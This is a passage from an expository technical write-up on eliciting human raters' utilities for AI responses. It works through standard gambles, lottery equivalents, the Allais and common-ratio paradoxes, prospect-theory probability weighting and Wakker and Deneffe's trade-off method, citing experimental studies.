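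One linking question for each additional prompt is enough in theory. Alternatively, the gambles for every prompt could share the same two anchors, such as the assistant saving the user an hour and wasting an hour of the user's time. This puts all the responses on one scale from the start, but raters then have to compare a letter with an amount of time.

### Five formats

In the table below, A again has a utility of 1 and C a utility of 0. For the question about time, saving 60 minutes has a utility of 1 and saving none has a utility of 0. The equations assume that the rater maximizes expected utility.

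| Format | Sample question | What the answer implies |
|---|---|---|
| Standard gamble | You can have B for sure, or a chance $p$ of A and otherwise C. At what $p$ are they equally good? | $u(B) = p$ |
| Certainty equivalent | An assistant has an even chance of saving you 60 minutes or none. What saving $t$, for sure, would be equally good? | $u(t) = 0.5$ |
| Lottery equivalent | You can have a 50% chance of B and otherwise C, or a chance $r$ of A and otherwise C. At what $r$ are they equally good? | $u(B) = r/0.5$ |
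| Multiple price list | Each of ten rows offers B for sure or a gamble between A and C. The chance of A rises from 10% to 100%. Where do you switch to the gamble? | A switch between 60% and 70% puts $u(B)$ between 0.6 and 0.7 |
| Random gamble pair | Would you rather have 60% A, 10% B and 30% C, or 30% A, 60% B and 10% C? | Choosing the first means $u(B)$ is at most 0.6 |

Certainty equivalents work well for money and time because the person running the study can adjust the sure amount as finely as necessary. Responses can't be adjusted this way, so the rater would have to find or write one exactly as good as an even chance of A or C. A standard gamble keeps the sure response and the two possible responses in the gamble fixed, and changes only the probability. Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, point out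 more generally that certainty equivalents need a rich set of outcomes, whereas the standard gamble needs only a rich set of probabilities. Their trade-off method, which removes the effect of the probabilities, also needs adjustable outcomes.

The standard gamble's main weakness is that one option is certain, and people tend to give certainty extra weight. *Lottery Equivalents* (McCord and de Neufville, 1986) therefore proposed comparing two gambles. The method also keeps the same anchors throughout and never uses one answer to construct the next question. It works with fixed texts, so it is the natural alternative for responses. But the rater has to think about two gambles at once, and dividing her answer by 0.5 doubles any error in it.

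A multiple price list shows a series of choices on one page. In a well-known list by the economists Holt and Laury, both options are gambles. The safer one pays $2.00 or $1.60, the riskier one pays $3.85 or $0.10, and the chance of the larger prize rises by ten percentage points per row. The riskier gamble has the higher average payoff from the fifth row onwards, but 56–81% of participants, depending on the stakes and conditions, stayed with the safer one for longer. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, warn that such lists are demanding and that the order and range of the rows can influence where people switch. They suggest letting people mark the switching point with a slider.

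Random gamble pairs are the easiest to explain, because the rater makes a single choice. *SimBench* (2025) reproduces an example from Choices13k, a dataset by Peterson and colleagues that contains 14,568 questions and choices from 14,711 online workers. One gambling machine pays $26 with a 95% chance and loses $1 otherwise. The other pays $21 with a 95% chance and $23 otherwise. The first pays more on average, $24.65 against $21.10, but only the second is sure to pay something. One answer reveals little about a person's utilities, so the researcher has to fit a model to many answers. An algorithm can reduce the number of questions needed by choosing each pair based on earlier answers.

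The standard gamble is usually the best choice for a handful of responses to one prompt. Random pairs are more useful when a developer wants to train on many prompts or test expected utility itself, because they can cover a wider variety of gambles.

### A standard gamble in five steps

Asking for the exact probability at which two options are equally good is hard on the rater. A series of choices is easier, and Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, used one because earlier evidence suggested that choices produce more consistent data. The most efficient series is bisection, in which each question uses the middle of the range that remains. For the user from the first section, who values B at 0.7, it goes like this, with probabilities rounded to whole percentages:

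| Chance of A in the gamble | Her choice | Range left for $u(B)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | B | 0.50 to 1 |
| 75% | Gamble | 0.50 to 0.75 |
| 63% | B | 0.63 to 0.75 |
| 69% | B | 0.69 to 0.75 |
| 72% | Gamble | 0.69 to 0.72 |

Each answer halves the range, so five questions reduce it to 1/32 of its original width, or about 0.03. A sixth would require the rater to distinguish a 70% chance from a 71% one, which most people probably can't do. One careless early answer can permanently exclude the true value, so the rater should confirm the final range, as Bleichrodt and colleagues' participants did.

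Bisection is useful when the developer needs a value for B, for instance to train a reward model. When the developer only has to choose between the bold and careful policies from the previous section, it is better to ask a single question at the break-even value of 71%. That question would settle the choice for this user, but five bisection questions would not.

### Showing the probabilities

People generally find "70 out of 100" easier to picture than a probability of 0.7. An icon array shows this as a grid of 100 small figures, 70 in one colour and 30 in another. However, a rater may take the figures for 100 users and answer the wrong question. Describing a bag of numbered tickets from which the assistant draws one makes it clearer that there is a single draw.

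The display should give the chances of both A and C, because giving only one can sway the rater's choice. Surgery for lung cancer, for example, appeals to more people when they read about the chance of living than when they read about the chance of dying. Neutral labels help for the same reason. Bleichrodt and colleagues called their two health states A and B. A developer should likewise avoid headings such as "harmful response", even though the rater needs to know that C is wrong.

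Wakker and Deneffe initially presented gambles as a table, but their participants preferred a tree with a branch for each outcome. In the life-satisfaction study, the screen hid information that was the same as in the previous question, and animations drew attention to what had changed. The same design would help with long responses, since raters wouldn't have to reread them for every question, but they should be able to reopen them.

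The position of an option can also affect the choice. *Utility Engineering* (2025), which measures the preferences of language models, presents each pair in both orders and combines the answers. It notes that human judgments also vary with context and framing. With human raters, it is usually enough to show half of them the sure response on the left and the other half the sure response on the right.

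### Real and hypothetical choices

Experimenters can pay out gambles over money. Workers in Choices13k received 10% of their reward as a bonus, although a loss only reduced the bonus to zero. Economists often have people answer many questions and then carry out one randomly selected choice. This gives people a reason to take every question seriously, but it turns the session into one large gamble. Treating each answer as a separate preference then relies on the independence axiom, which is awkward if the aim is to test that axiom.

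Responses are harder to deliver as prizes. A rater who has read A, B and C already has the information in all three, so she loses nothing if the draw gives her C. A developer can avoid this problem by using longer pieces of work. Raters could submit their own requests, judge short descriptions of three finished reports, and receive only the report that the draw selects. This works if the worst outcome is a dull report, but nobody should give people dangerous medical advice to make an experiment realistic, so questions about serious harm must stay hypothetical.

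Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that hypothetical choices between gambles are a poor guide to how people handle actual risks, and recommend against relying on them. In Holt and Laury's experiments, participants took fewer risks when they would receive the money. Raising the stakes made them more cautious when payments were real, but had little effect when payments were imaginary. If raters are similarly less cautious when medical advice is imaginary, they will accept the gamble at too low a chance of A. The developer will then underestimate how much raters value B, and may train a model that takes more risks than its users want.

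Clatterbuck and colleagues also report that different methods often disagree, even about which of two people is more cautious. This is worse than a bias that affects everyone equally, which a developer could estimate and correct. If one method shows that Maya values B more than Tom does and another shows the reverse, the developer doesn't know which of them should get the careful policy.

Studies of utility measurement also show that the format of a question affects the answer. In *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, Hershey and Schoemaker (1985) measured the same people's utilities with certainty equivalents and standard gambles, and the standard gambles gave systematically higher values. In *Risk-risk versus standard gamble procedures for measuring health state utilities*, Dolan, Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995) found that results from standard gambles also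 differed substantially from those from choices between two risky options. In Bleichrodt and colleagues' experiment with economics students, the median utility of living for 24 years with moderate pain and some trouble walking was 0.68 by the standard gamble and 0.49 by a lottery equivalent. If these were values for B and two policies broke even at 0.6, the developer's choice of policy would depend on the format of the question.

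Most of the evidence Clatterbuck and colleagues review is about money, and Bleichrodt and colleagues note that the effect of real payments varies by task. Ordinary feedback has reliability problems too. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from RLHF data, the majority judgment about harm changed for 18.6% of prompts.

Clatterbuck and colleagues would rather ask people to rate their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and then match each person with a more cautious or less cautious AI agent. In a survey of about 22,000 Germans, this question gave a fairly reliable estimate of people's attitudes to risk. The question may be a good way to choose between ready-made agents, but a developer can't learn from it whether Maya thinks a cautious answer about painkillers is nearly as good as a correct one.

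For developers who use hypothetical choices anyway, Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend questions that are specific to one domain, coarse, and as close as possible to real decisions. A developer could follow this advice by using medical gambles only for medical prompts and stopping the bisection after three questions, which leaves a range about 0.13 wide. It would also be sensible to give some raters the lottery equivalent, and to rely on the result only if B falls on the same side of the break-even value in both formats.

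## How answers to gambles break expected utility

The standard gamble and the other formats convert a rater's answer into a utility by assuming that she maximizes expected utility. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published two thought experiments in which many people's choices violate this assumption. His prizes were 100 million and 500 million francs, but the same choices can be posed with AI responses as the prizes.

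Suppose a rater has asked an assistant to compare the care homes near her father. The report may be excellent (G), solid (S) or useless (F), and she makes two choices:

- In the sure-thing pair, she can have S for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of G, an 89% chance of S and a 1% chance of F.
- In the long-shot pair, she can have an 11% chance of S and otherwise F, or a 10% chance of G and otherwise F.

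With Allais's prizes, many people take the certain option in the sure-thing pair and try for the top prize in the long-shot pair. Both choices sound sensible. A 1% risk of ending up with nothing seems a lot to accept when a good result is there for the taking, whereas 10% and 11% are such similar odds that one may as well try for the better prize. But no utilities fit both choices:

$$u(S) > 0.10\,u(G)+0.89\,u(S)+0.01\,u(F) \iff 0.11\,u(S) > 0.10\,u(G)+0.01\,u(F)$$

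$$0.10\,u(G)+0.90\,u(F) > 0.11\,u(S)+0.89\,u(F) \iff 0.11\,u(S) < 0.10\,u(G)+0.01\,u(F)$$

If F is worth 0 and G is worth 1, choosing S for certain implies that S is worth more than 0.91, but trying for G in the long-shot pair implies that S is worth less than 0.91.

Imagining 100 numbered tickets makes it easier to see which axiom these choices violate:

| Ticket drawn | Sure-thing pair: S for certain | Sure-thing pair: gamble | Long-shot pair: 11% chance of S | Long-shot pair: 10% chance of G |
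|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–89 | S | S | F | F |
| 90–99 | S | G | S | G |
| 100 | S | F | S | F |

The two pairs differ only in tickets 1–89, and within each pair the rater gets the same report on those tickets whichever option she picks. The independence axiom therefore requires her to ignore them and choose the same way in both pairs. Economists call violating the axiom in this way the Allais paradox, or the common-consequence effect.

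Allais's other thought experiment, which produces the common-ratio effect, compares a certain prize with a 98% chance of a larger one, then divides both chances by 100. In the best-known version, with reports as the prizes, the sure-thing pair is S for certain or an 80% chance of G. The long-shot pair divides both chances by four, giving a 25% chance of S or a 20% chance of G, and the rater gets F otherwise. Someone who maximizes expected utility takes the safer option in both pairs if S is worth more than 0.8, and in neither if it is worth less. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested these probabilities in 1979 with prizes of $3,000 and $4,000. As Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) recount in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, 80% of participants took the certain $3,000, but 65% preferred the 20% chance of $4,000 to the 25% chance of $3,000. If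 raters treated reports the same way, a developer would conclude from the sure-thing pair that most raters value S above 0.8, and from the long-shot pair that most value it below 0.8.

### Weighting the probabilities

Kahneman and Tversky explained such choices with prospect theory, which describes how people choose rather than how they ought to. In this theory, people act as if a stated probability $p$ were a different number, $w(p)$. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman proposed the formula

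$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

If $\gamma$ is 1, $w(p)$ equals $p$ and nothing is distorted. Their estimates, from the choices of 25 graduate students about money, were 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With 0.61, small chances count for more than they should and large ones for less:

| Stated chance | 1% | 10% | 11% | 20% | 25% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
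|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.055 | 0.186 | 0.195 | 0.261 | 0.291 | 0.421 | 0.607 | 0.912 |

An increase from 99% to 100% adds 0.088 to the weight, about ten times as much as an increase from 10% to 11%.

The 1979 version of prospect theory weighted each outcome's probability separately, which has absurd consequences. Imagine ten excellent reports that differ slightly in quality. Ten 1% chances, one for each report, would have a total weight of 0.55, while a 10% chance of the best report would have a weight of 0.186. The rater would prefer the ten small chances, even though they can only give her the same report or a slightly worse one.

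The 1992 version avoids this by ranking the outcomes and weighting the chance of getting a given outcome or better. Van de Kuilen and Wakker (2009), in *The Midweight Method to Measure Attitudes towards Risk and Ambiguity*, give the formula for three outcomes, with $x_1$ the best and $x_3$ the worst:

$$w(p_1)\,u(x_1) + \left[w(p_1+p_2)-w(p_1)\right]u(x_2) + \left[1-w(p_1+p_2)\right]u(x_3)$$

In the gamble from Allais's sure-thing pair, G gets a weight of 0.186, F gets 1 − 0.912 = 0.088, and S gets the remaining 0.726. The 1% chance of a useless report counts almost nine times as much as it should. The rater prefers S for certain if $u(S) > 0.186 + 0.726u(S)$, which simplifies to $u(S) > 0.68$. In the long-shot pair, she tries for G if $0.195u(S) < 0.186$, or $u(S) < 0.95$. Anyone whose utility for S is between these two values makes the choices that Allais described. By the same reasoning,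 anyone whose utility for S is between 0.61 and 0.90 shows the common-ratio effect.

These weights would also explain why different formats give different utilities. Suppose a rater's true utility for response B is 0.7. In a standard gamble, she finds B as good as an 89% chance of the best response, because an 89% chance has a weight of 0.7, so the developer overestimates her utility as 0.89. In the lottery equivalent, she finds a 50% chance of B as good as about a 25.6% chance of the best response, and the developer divides 0.256 by 0.5 to get 0.51, which is too low. The gap between 0.68 and 0.49 among Bleichrodt and colleagues' economics students ran in the same direction. Developers can partly correct the distortion, but only if they have a good estimate of the weights.

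Prospect theory also measures outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and Tversky and Kahneman estimated that losses count 2.25 times as much as gains. Suppose an assistant has an even chance of saving someone 40 minutes or wasting 20, so that on average it saves ten. Prospect theory gives a 50% chance a weight of 0.421 for a gain and 0.454 for a loss. If utility is proportional to time, the gain counts as 0.421 × 40 = 16.8 and the loss as 0.454 × 2.25 × 20 = 20.4, so the person turns the assistant down. The developer may not know which figures apply, because whether a useless report feels like a loss or like no gain depends on what the person expected.

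Fitting a formula also forces the estimates to take its shape. Van de Kuilen and Wakker point out that an error in the estimated utilities can cause a compensating error in the weights. Their method, which uses no formula, gave results broadly in line with earlier ones, although the 64 students they analysed were more pessimistic than usual. They had excluded another 14 for erratic or mechanical answers, such as always choosing the option on the left.

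### How common the violations are

Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the paradox fragile. The same economists then did the same for the common-ratio effect, and Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, give the results for both:

| | Allais paradox | Common-ratio effect |
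|---|---|---|
| Experimental designs | 81 | 143 |
| Pairs of choices | 8,947 | 14,909 |
| Designs with the usual effect | 46.9% | 59.4% |
| Designs with no clear effect | 33.3% | 30.1% |
| Designs with the reverse effect | 19.8% | 10.5% |

In the reverse effect, people who switch mostly gamble in the sure-thing pair and play safe in the long-shot pair.

The results vary widely with how the gambles are described, what the prizes are and who is asked. In Conlisk's 1989 experiment, which Blavatskyy and colleagues include in their data, 44% of 236 participants made Allais's choices and 7% made the reverse ones. When Conlisk described the gambles in three steps to 212 other people, 11% made Allais's choices and 17% made the reverse ones. In a representative Dutch sample, Huck and Müller (2012) found that about 34% made Allais's choices when the prizes were imaginary millions, 15% when they were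 small imaginary sums and 19% when they were small real sums. Among 79 students in a laboratory, 5% did so with small imaginary prizes.

The reverse effect can be just as strong. In one experiment by Baillon and colleagues, 56% of 155 participants made the reverse choices and 3% made Allais's. With reports as the prizes, their sure-thing pair would offer a choice between S for certain and a gamble with a 20% chance of G, a 55% chance of S and a 25% chance of F. This gamble is much more likely to end badly than Allais's, and if the result isn't S, it is no more likely to be G than F.

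Blavatskyy and colleagues found the Allais paradox most often with large hypothetical prizes, a middle prize close in value to the top one, and gambles written out as plain probabilities. A feedback question about medical advice could easily meet all three conditions, because the harm has to be hypothetical, a cautious answer may be nearly as good as a correct one, and percentages are the simplest way to state the chances. The common-ratio effect was more likely under the same three conditions, and when the long-shot pair had very small chances.

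Many experimenters have also reused the original numbers. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) took the share of participants who showed the usual pattern and subtracted the share who showed the reverse. For the Allais paradox, this difference averaged 17 percentage points in the 34 experiments that used Allais's own probabilities and −3 points in the other 47. For the common-ratio effect, it was 30 points with Kahneman and Tversky's probabilities and 19 points with other probabilities.

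McGranaghan and colleagues then asked 2,102 people online how large the top prize had to be before a gamble was as good as its safer alternative, using 20 combinations of probabilities. With probabilities near the classic ones, they found both the common-ratio effect and the Allais paradox. But the common-ratio effect disappeared when the chances in the long-shot pair were at least half those in the sure-thing pair, and the Allais paradox reversed when the gamble's odds were poor, with people more willing to gamble in the sure-thing pair. For reports, one such case would be a sure-thing pair of S for certain against 3% G, 90% S and 7% F, with a long-shot pair of a 10% chance of S against a 3% chance of G. People seemed to like adding a small chance of a gamble to a certain prize, and McGranaghan and colleagues know of no prominent theory, including prospect theory, that predicts this combination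 of results. Preferences also varied a great deal between individuals, and the most common pattern accounted for only 15% of observations.

A large replication is more favourable to prospect theory. Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put Kahneman and Tversky's questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, changing only the currencies and amounts. The results replicated for 94% of the questions, and for 12 of the 13 comparisons between questions that Kahneman and Tversky had used as evidence, though the effects were somewhat weaker. This is good evidence that the original results weren't a fluke of the 1970s. It doesn't show that the same thing happens with other probabilities, where McGranaghan and colleagues found that the theory did poorly. A commentary on the replication, *Replications will not help*,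 adds that repeating an effect doesn't explain it.

### Could it be random error?

People might have ordinary expected utilities and make mistakes when they choose. A rater who values S at 0.85 should choose the safer option in both common-ratio pairs. In the sure-thing pair, its advantage in expected utility is 0.85 − 0.80 = 0.05. In the long-shot pair, the probabilities are a quarter as large, so the advantage is only 0.0125. If her errors follow the Bradley-Terry curve, with the difference in utility multiplied by 40, she picks the safer option 88% of the time in the sure-thing pair and 62% of the time in the long-shot pair. An experimenter might call this difference of 26 percentage points a common-ratio effect, although her preferences satisfy every axiom of expected utility.

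McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to avoid this problem by asking 900 people for amounts instead of choices. With Kahneman and Tversky's numbers, a participant would say what certain sum is as good as an 80% chance of $4,000, and then what sum would make a 25% chance of winning it as good as a 20% chance of $4,000. Under expected utility the two sums are the same, and errors should cancel out over many answers. The researchers found no systematic common-ratio preference.

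Echenique and Tserenjigmid object that the errors don't necessarily cancel. If errors affect a person's utility, and her utility isn't proportional to money, equal errors up and down in utility become unequal errors in dollars. They propose counting a design as a violation only if a majority picks the safer option in the sure-thing pair and a majority picks the riskier one in the long-shot pair. By this test, 41% of the 143 earlier designs show the common-ratio effect and 7% show the reverse. In the 2024 experiment, both figures are 10%.

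The majority test works well for one person's errors but is less reliable for a group. Suppose 60% of raters value S at 0.85 and 40% value it at 0.6, and all of them maximize expected utility with the errors described above. Those who value S at 0.6 almost never choose it in the sure-thing pair, but they pick the safer option by mistake 12% of the time in the long-shot pair. Overall, 53% choose the safer option in the sure-thing pair and 42% in the long-shot pair, so the majority choice switches even though nobody's preferences violate an axiom. McGranaghan and colleagues make the same point in general terms. However, a test that reports a violation only when errors could not have produced the pattern is nearly useless. When Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated 10,000 experiments on people who follow prospect theory, such a test detected the violation in three of them, while the majority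 test detected it in 9,727.

Studying individuals avoids the problem of pooling people with different preferences. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues had 115 students in Zurich make each choice 11 times for real money, and recorded their response times. Participants gave the same answer all 11 times in only 42% of cases, so the choices were noisy. The researchers concluded that a student preferred an option only if, counting her choices from fastest to slowest, its count never fell below the other's. A student who picks S eight times out of 11 passes this test if her three other choices were slow, but fails if her fastest choice was the gamble. Because the test uses response times as well as choices, it needs no assumption about how the noise is distributed.

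Students passed this test in 89% of cases. Among those who passed it for both pairs of a common-ratio problem, 52–65% preferred the gamble in the long-shot pair, depending on the prizes, while only 9–14% preferred it in the sure-thing pair. The Allais results were weaker. In two of the three problems, just over half preferred the gamble in the long-shot pair and about a third preferred it in the sure-thing pair, while the other problem showed no real difference. I.i.d. errors of the Bradley-Terry kind can't explain the common-ratio effect, at least near the classic probabilities. Errors probably explain part of the effect's size in ordinary experiments, where people answer once.

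### Complexity, and getting nothing

People may also distort probabilities because combining them with prizes is hard. *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) tested this by comparing gambles with riskless "mirrors". If ten of 100 boxes each contain $25 and the rest are empty, the gamble pays the contents of one randomly chosen box, while the mirror pays the average of all the boxes, which is $2.50 for certain. Participants had to work out the average themselves. They priced mirrors much as they priced gambles, too high when few boxes held money and too low when most did. Because mirrors carry no risk, attitudes to risk can't explain why participants mispriced them.

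Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues replied that about three quarters of the participants got at least one comprehension question wrong and may have mistaken mirrors for gambles. Those who answered every question correctly typically priced the mirrors at their true value but still showed the usual pattern for gambles. Oprea stands by his conclusion. If the critics are right, the experiment is less useful as evidence about prospect theory than as evidence of how many people misunderstand instructions, which a developer also needs to know.

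*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of identifying mistaken choices: looking for the same behaviour in a task where it is plainly a mistake, as Oprea does; looking for specific misconceptions; and asking people how confident they are in their choices. In the paper's experiments on risky choice, the three approaches identified different choices as mistakes. So a developer can't use just one of them to remove the errors and treat whatever remains as a person's true attitude to risk.

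Incekara-Hafalir, Kim and Stecher (2020) offer a simpler explanation, that people hate to come away with nothing. Their experiments supported this "zero effect" and gave little or no support to the idea that certainty itself is attractive. F is a useless report, which amounts to nothing, so if they are right, replacing it with a poor but usable report should remove much of the Allais paradox, even though S would still be certain.

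People's answers also depend on how they are asked to respond. *Ranking versus Choice in the Elicitation of Preferences* finds that the common-ratio effect may come largely from asking people to choose between two options at a time, though other violations persist when people rank the options instead. *The Common Ratio Effect in Choice, Pricing, and Happiness Tasks* (Schneider and Shor, 2016) also finds systematic differences between choosing gambles, pricing them, and rating how happy they would make someone.

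### What the cause means for feedback questions

If the violations reflect what people want, better questions won't remove them, and a reward model that weights utilities by their stated probabilities will sometimes pick the wrong action. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish agents that act as a user's proxy, which should copy the user's attitude to risk, from ready-made tools, whose attitude to risk the developer sets. A proxy for the rater with the care-home report would deliver S when S was certain, and try for G when failure was likely either way. To train such a proxy, the developer would have to learn the rater's probability weights as well as her utilities.

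If the cause is random error, averaging utilities is fine, but the developer needs more answers. Asking each question several times, with other questions in between, shows how consistent a rater is. Avoiding gambles in which every good outcome is unlikely also helps, because their expected utilities differ little and raters often make errors. The lottery equivalent partly shares this drawback, since it halves the chance of getting B.

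If people are struggling with the arithmetic, the developer should make the gambles easier to understand. Showing tickets instead of percentages, giving practice questions and checking comprehension all take little effort. In Blavatskyy and colleagues' analysis, describing gambles as plain probabilities rather than in stages raised the chance of the common-ratio pattern by 21 percentage points. But fewer violations don't prove that people have understood better. A display that separates out tickets 1–89 encourages the rater to ignore them, so her answers may satisfy independence even if she doesn't accept it.

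Random gamble pairs are a weak test of expected utility. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated a person who follows prospect theory and tested 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. The simulated person showed the common-ratio effect in only 383 of them, all with options of similar average value. A developer could therefore collect thousands of answers that expected utility fits well and still be wrong about decisions between options of similar value.

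None of these experiments used AI responses. Blavatskyy and colleagues excluded the few common-ratio studies with non-monetary outcomes, and Clatterbuck and colleagues, who write about AI agents, illustrate the Allais paradox with millions of dollars. People rating AI responses might violate expected utility more or less often than people choosing between monetary gambles. A rater can't calculate the average of a solid report and a useless one, so she may rely more on a feeling that certainty is safe. But a poor report matters much less to her than a lost fortune, and Huck and Müller's participants violated expected utility far less often when the stakes were small.

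A developer could use the care-home reports to test what causes the violations. The same raters would answer both of Allais's pairs and both common-ratio pairs several times each, and the developer would record their response times. Half of the raters would see percentages and half would see tickets, and some would see a poor but usable report in place of F. If violations fell sharply with tickets, the likely cause would be the arithmetic. If they fell when a usable report replaced F, the likely cause would be the zero effect. Violations that remained after both changes, among raters who answered consistently, would be hard to explain by anything but the raters' attitude to risk.

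## Measuring utility with the trade-off method

Wakker and Deneffe's trade-off method pairs gambles so that raters' distortion of probabilities cancels out, which means a developer doesn't have to estimate it. The method needs adjustable outcomes, so it is easier to explain with time than with responses.

### Equal steps in minutes

Suppose an assistant takes over a chore, and a coin toss determines how many minutes this saves the user. A rater compares two gambles. The first saves her 30 minutes on heads and 10 on tails. The second saves her X minutes on heads and nothing on tails. The second is worse on tails, so X has to be more than 30 to make up for it. The developer adjusts X until the rater finds the gambles equally good, which happens at 45.

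The next question replaces 30 with 45, so she compares 45 minutes on heads and 10 on tails with Y minutes on heads and 0 on tails. She finds them equally good when Y is 65. The coin stays the same throughout, as do the 0 and 10 minutes on tails, which Wakker and Deneffe call the reference outcomes.

If she maximizes expected utility, her two answers mean that

$$\tfrac12 u(45)+\tfrac12 u(0)=\tfrac12 u(30)+\tfrac12 u(10)$$

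$$\tfrac12 u(65)+\tfrac12 u(0)=\tfrac12 u(45)+\tfrac12 u(10)$$

and therefore

$$u(45)-u(30)=u(10)-u(0)=u(65)-u(45)$$

Both increases make up for the same 10 minutes on tails, so 30, 45 and 65 are equally spaced in utility. If she answers 90 and 120 to two more questions, the chain has four equal steps, and the developer can set its ends at 0 and 1:

| Minutes saved | 30 | 45 | 65 | 90 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
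| Her utility | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Utility if every minute counted equally | 0 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 1 |

The steps grow from 15 minutes to 30, so an extra minute is worth less to her the more time she is already saving.

### Why the weights cancel

Now suppose that she weights probabilities as Tversky and Kahneman estimated. An even chance of the better outcome gets a weight of 0.421, which leaves 0.579 for the worse one. Her answers then mean that

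$$0.421\,[u(45)-u(30)]=0.579\,[u(10)-u(0)]=0.421\,[u(65)-u(45)]$$

Dividing by 0.421 shows that the two steps are still equal. The developer only needs to know that the weight is above zero and stays the same from question to question, not its value. The table is therefore correct under both prospect theory and rank-dependent utility, a related theory that treats losses and gains alike.

The same weights would distort her certainty equivalents, as they do standard gambles. She would find an even chance of 30 or 120 minutes as good as about 59 minutes for sure. The developer would then give 59 minutes a utility of 0.5, but its true utility is about 0.42.

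The weights cancel only if the outcomes on heads are always better than those on tails, or always worse. Suppose the reference outcomes were 40 and 50 minutes instead of 0 and 10, and the chain again started at 30. Someone with the same weights who valued every minute equally would answer about 37, 46, 59 and 72. Heads gives the worse outcome at the start of the chain and the better one by the end, so its weight changes. The steps grow from about 7 minutes to about 14, and the developer would wrongly conclude that extra minutes lose value.

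Someone who maximizes expected utility would give evenly spaced answers wherever the reference outcomes were, so comparing chains also tests the theory. In *A Simple Tool for Qualitatively Testing, Quantitatively Measuring, and Normatively Justifying Savage's Subjective Expected Utility*, Köbberling and Wakker (2004) proved that if preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and people prefer more money to less, expected utility holds exactly when the answers to such questions never imply different sizes for the same step. They also report an informal experiment with two chains of money amounts, one with the reference outcomes below the whole chain and one with them above it. The two chains didn't differ significantly. But rank-dependent utility predicts the same result, because the ranking never changes within either chain. A stricter test would put the reference outcomes in the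 middle of a chain.

### Years of life and sums of money

Wakker and Deneffe tried the method in two experiments with imaginary stakes. In one, 54 economics students, psychology students and medical residents imagined having one of two diseases, without knowing which, and chose between two operations. How long they would live depended on the disease and the operation. The reference outcomes were two and five years, and the chain started at six. In the other experiment, 42 finance researchers and economics students chose between investments whose return depended on who won an election. The trade-off questions gave no exact probabilities, because Wakker and Deneffe wanted to test the method in difficult conditions.

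They analysed 41 people's answers about years and 36 people's answers about money. On average, the equally spaced points for years of life were 6, 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5, so later years were worth less than earlier ones. The same people then gave certainty equivalents, and most of the money group and 20 of the life group also answered standard gambles. The results for the midpoint of the chain were:

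| | Years of life | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the midpoint in the range, by trade-off questions | 45.8% | 47.5% |
| Position of the midpoint in the range, by certainty equivalents | 39.2% | 46.2% |
| Chance of the top outcome judged as good as the midpoint | 70% | 56% |

If expected utility held, the first two figures in each column would match and the last would be 50%. The standard gamble results differed from this prediction in both experiments, but the certainty equivalent results differed clearly only for years of life.

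Utility curved about as much for years of life as for money when measured with trade-off questions, but far more for years of life when measured with standard gambles. Wakker and Deneffe therefore attribute people's greater caution about their lives to departures from expected utility, such as giving certainty extra weight, rather than to the curvature of utility. They also suggest that people who answer with a probability pay too much attention to probabilities, which would explain why the standard gambles were the furthest off.

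This interpretation fits the data well, but with about 40 people in each group, the experiments could have missed a moderate difference in curvature. The trade-off questions also always came first, so practice or fatigue may have affected the other formats. If the interpretation is right, a rater who demands much better odds to gamble on a medical answer than on a film recommendation may not rate the cautious option any higher on her utility scale for medical answers than on her scale for films. Instead, she may depart further from expected utility when her health is at stake.

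### When the outcomes are texts

Wakker and Deneffe point out that the outcomes needn't be numbers. But the method requires adjusting an outcome until two gambles are equally good, and a developer can't adjust the warmth of a condolence letter that finely.

One solution is to vary something else and use the texts as reference outcomes, which never have to change. Suppose the developer has a curt, a plain and a warm letter, and has already measured the rater's utility for time. Heads now saves her some time, and tails gets her a letter. She gives two answers:

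- 45 minutes or the plain letter is as good as 90 minutes or the curt letter.
- 45 minutes or the warm letter is as good as 65 minutes or the plain letter.

The improvement from curt to plain makes up for the difference between 90 and 45 minutes, which is 0.5 on her scale for time. The improvement from plain to warm makes up for the difference between 65 and 45 minutes, which is 0.25. The plain letter is therefore two thirds of the way from the curt letter to the warm one. The weights cancel as before, provided she would rather save 45 minutes than get any of the letters and doesn't see any of them as a loss. If the answers cover only a few minutes, the developer can probably skip measuring the curve for time, since utility is almost a straight line over a small range.

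Money would work in the same way, and amounts can differ by as little as a cent, but a developer shouldn't measure a curve for money and use it for time, or the reverse. Diecidue (2020), in *Risking time is like risking money for the representative individual*, measured both curves in 131 people. The average curves were very similar, but people's results for time were almost uncorrelated with their results for money. Measurement error may explain some of this, since it lowers any correlation. Other studies disagree about the averages too. Festjens, Bruyneel and colleagues (2015), in *Time-based versus money-based decision making under risk*, found similar attitudes to risk for both, while *Eliciting Prospect Theory When Consequences Are Measured in Time Units* reports a straighter curve and weaker loss aversion for time than for money.

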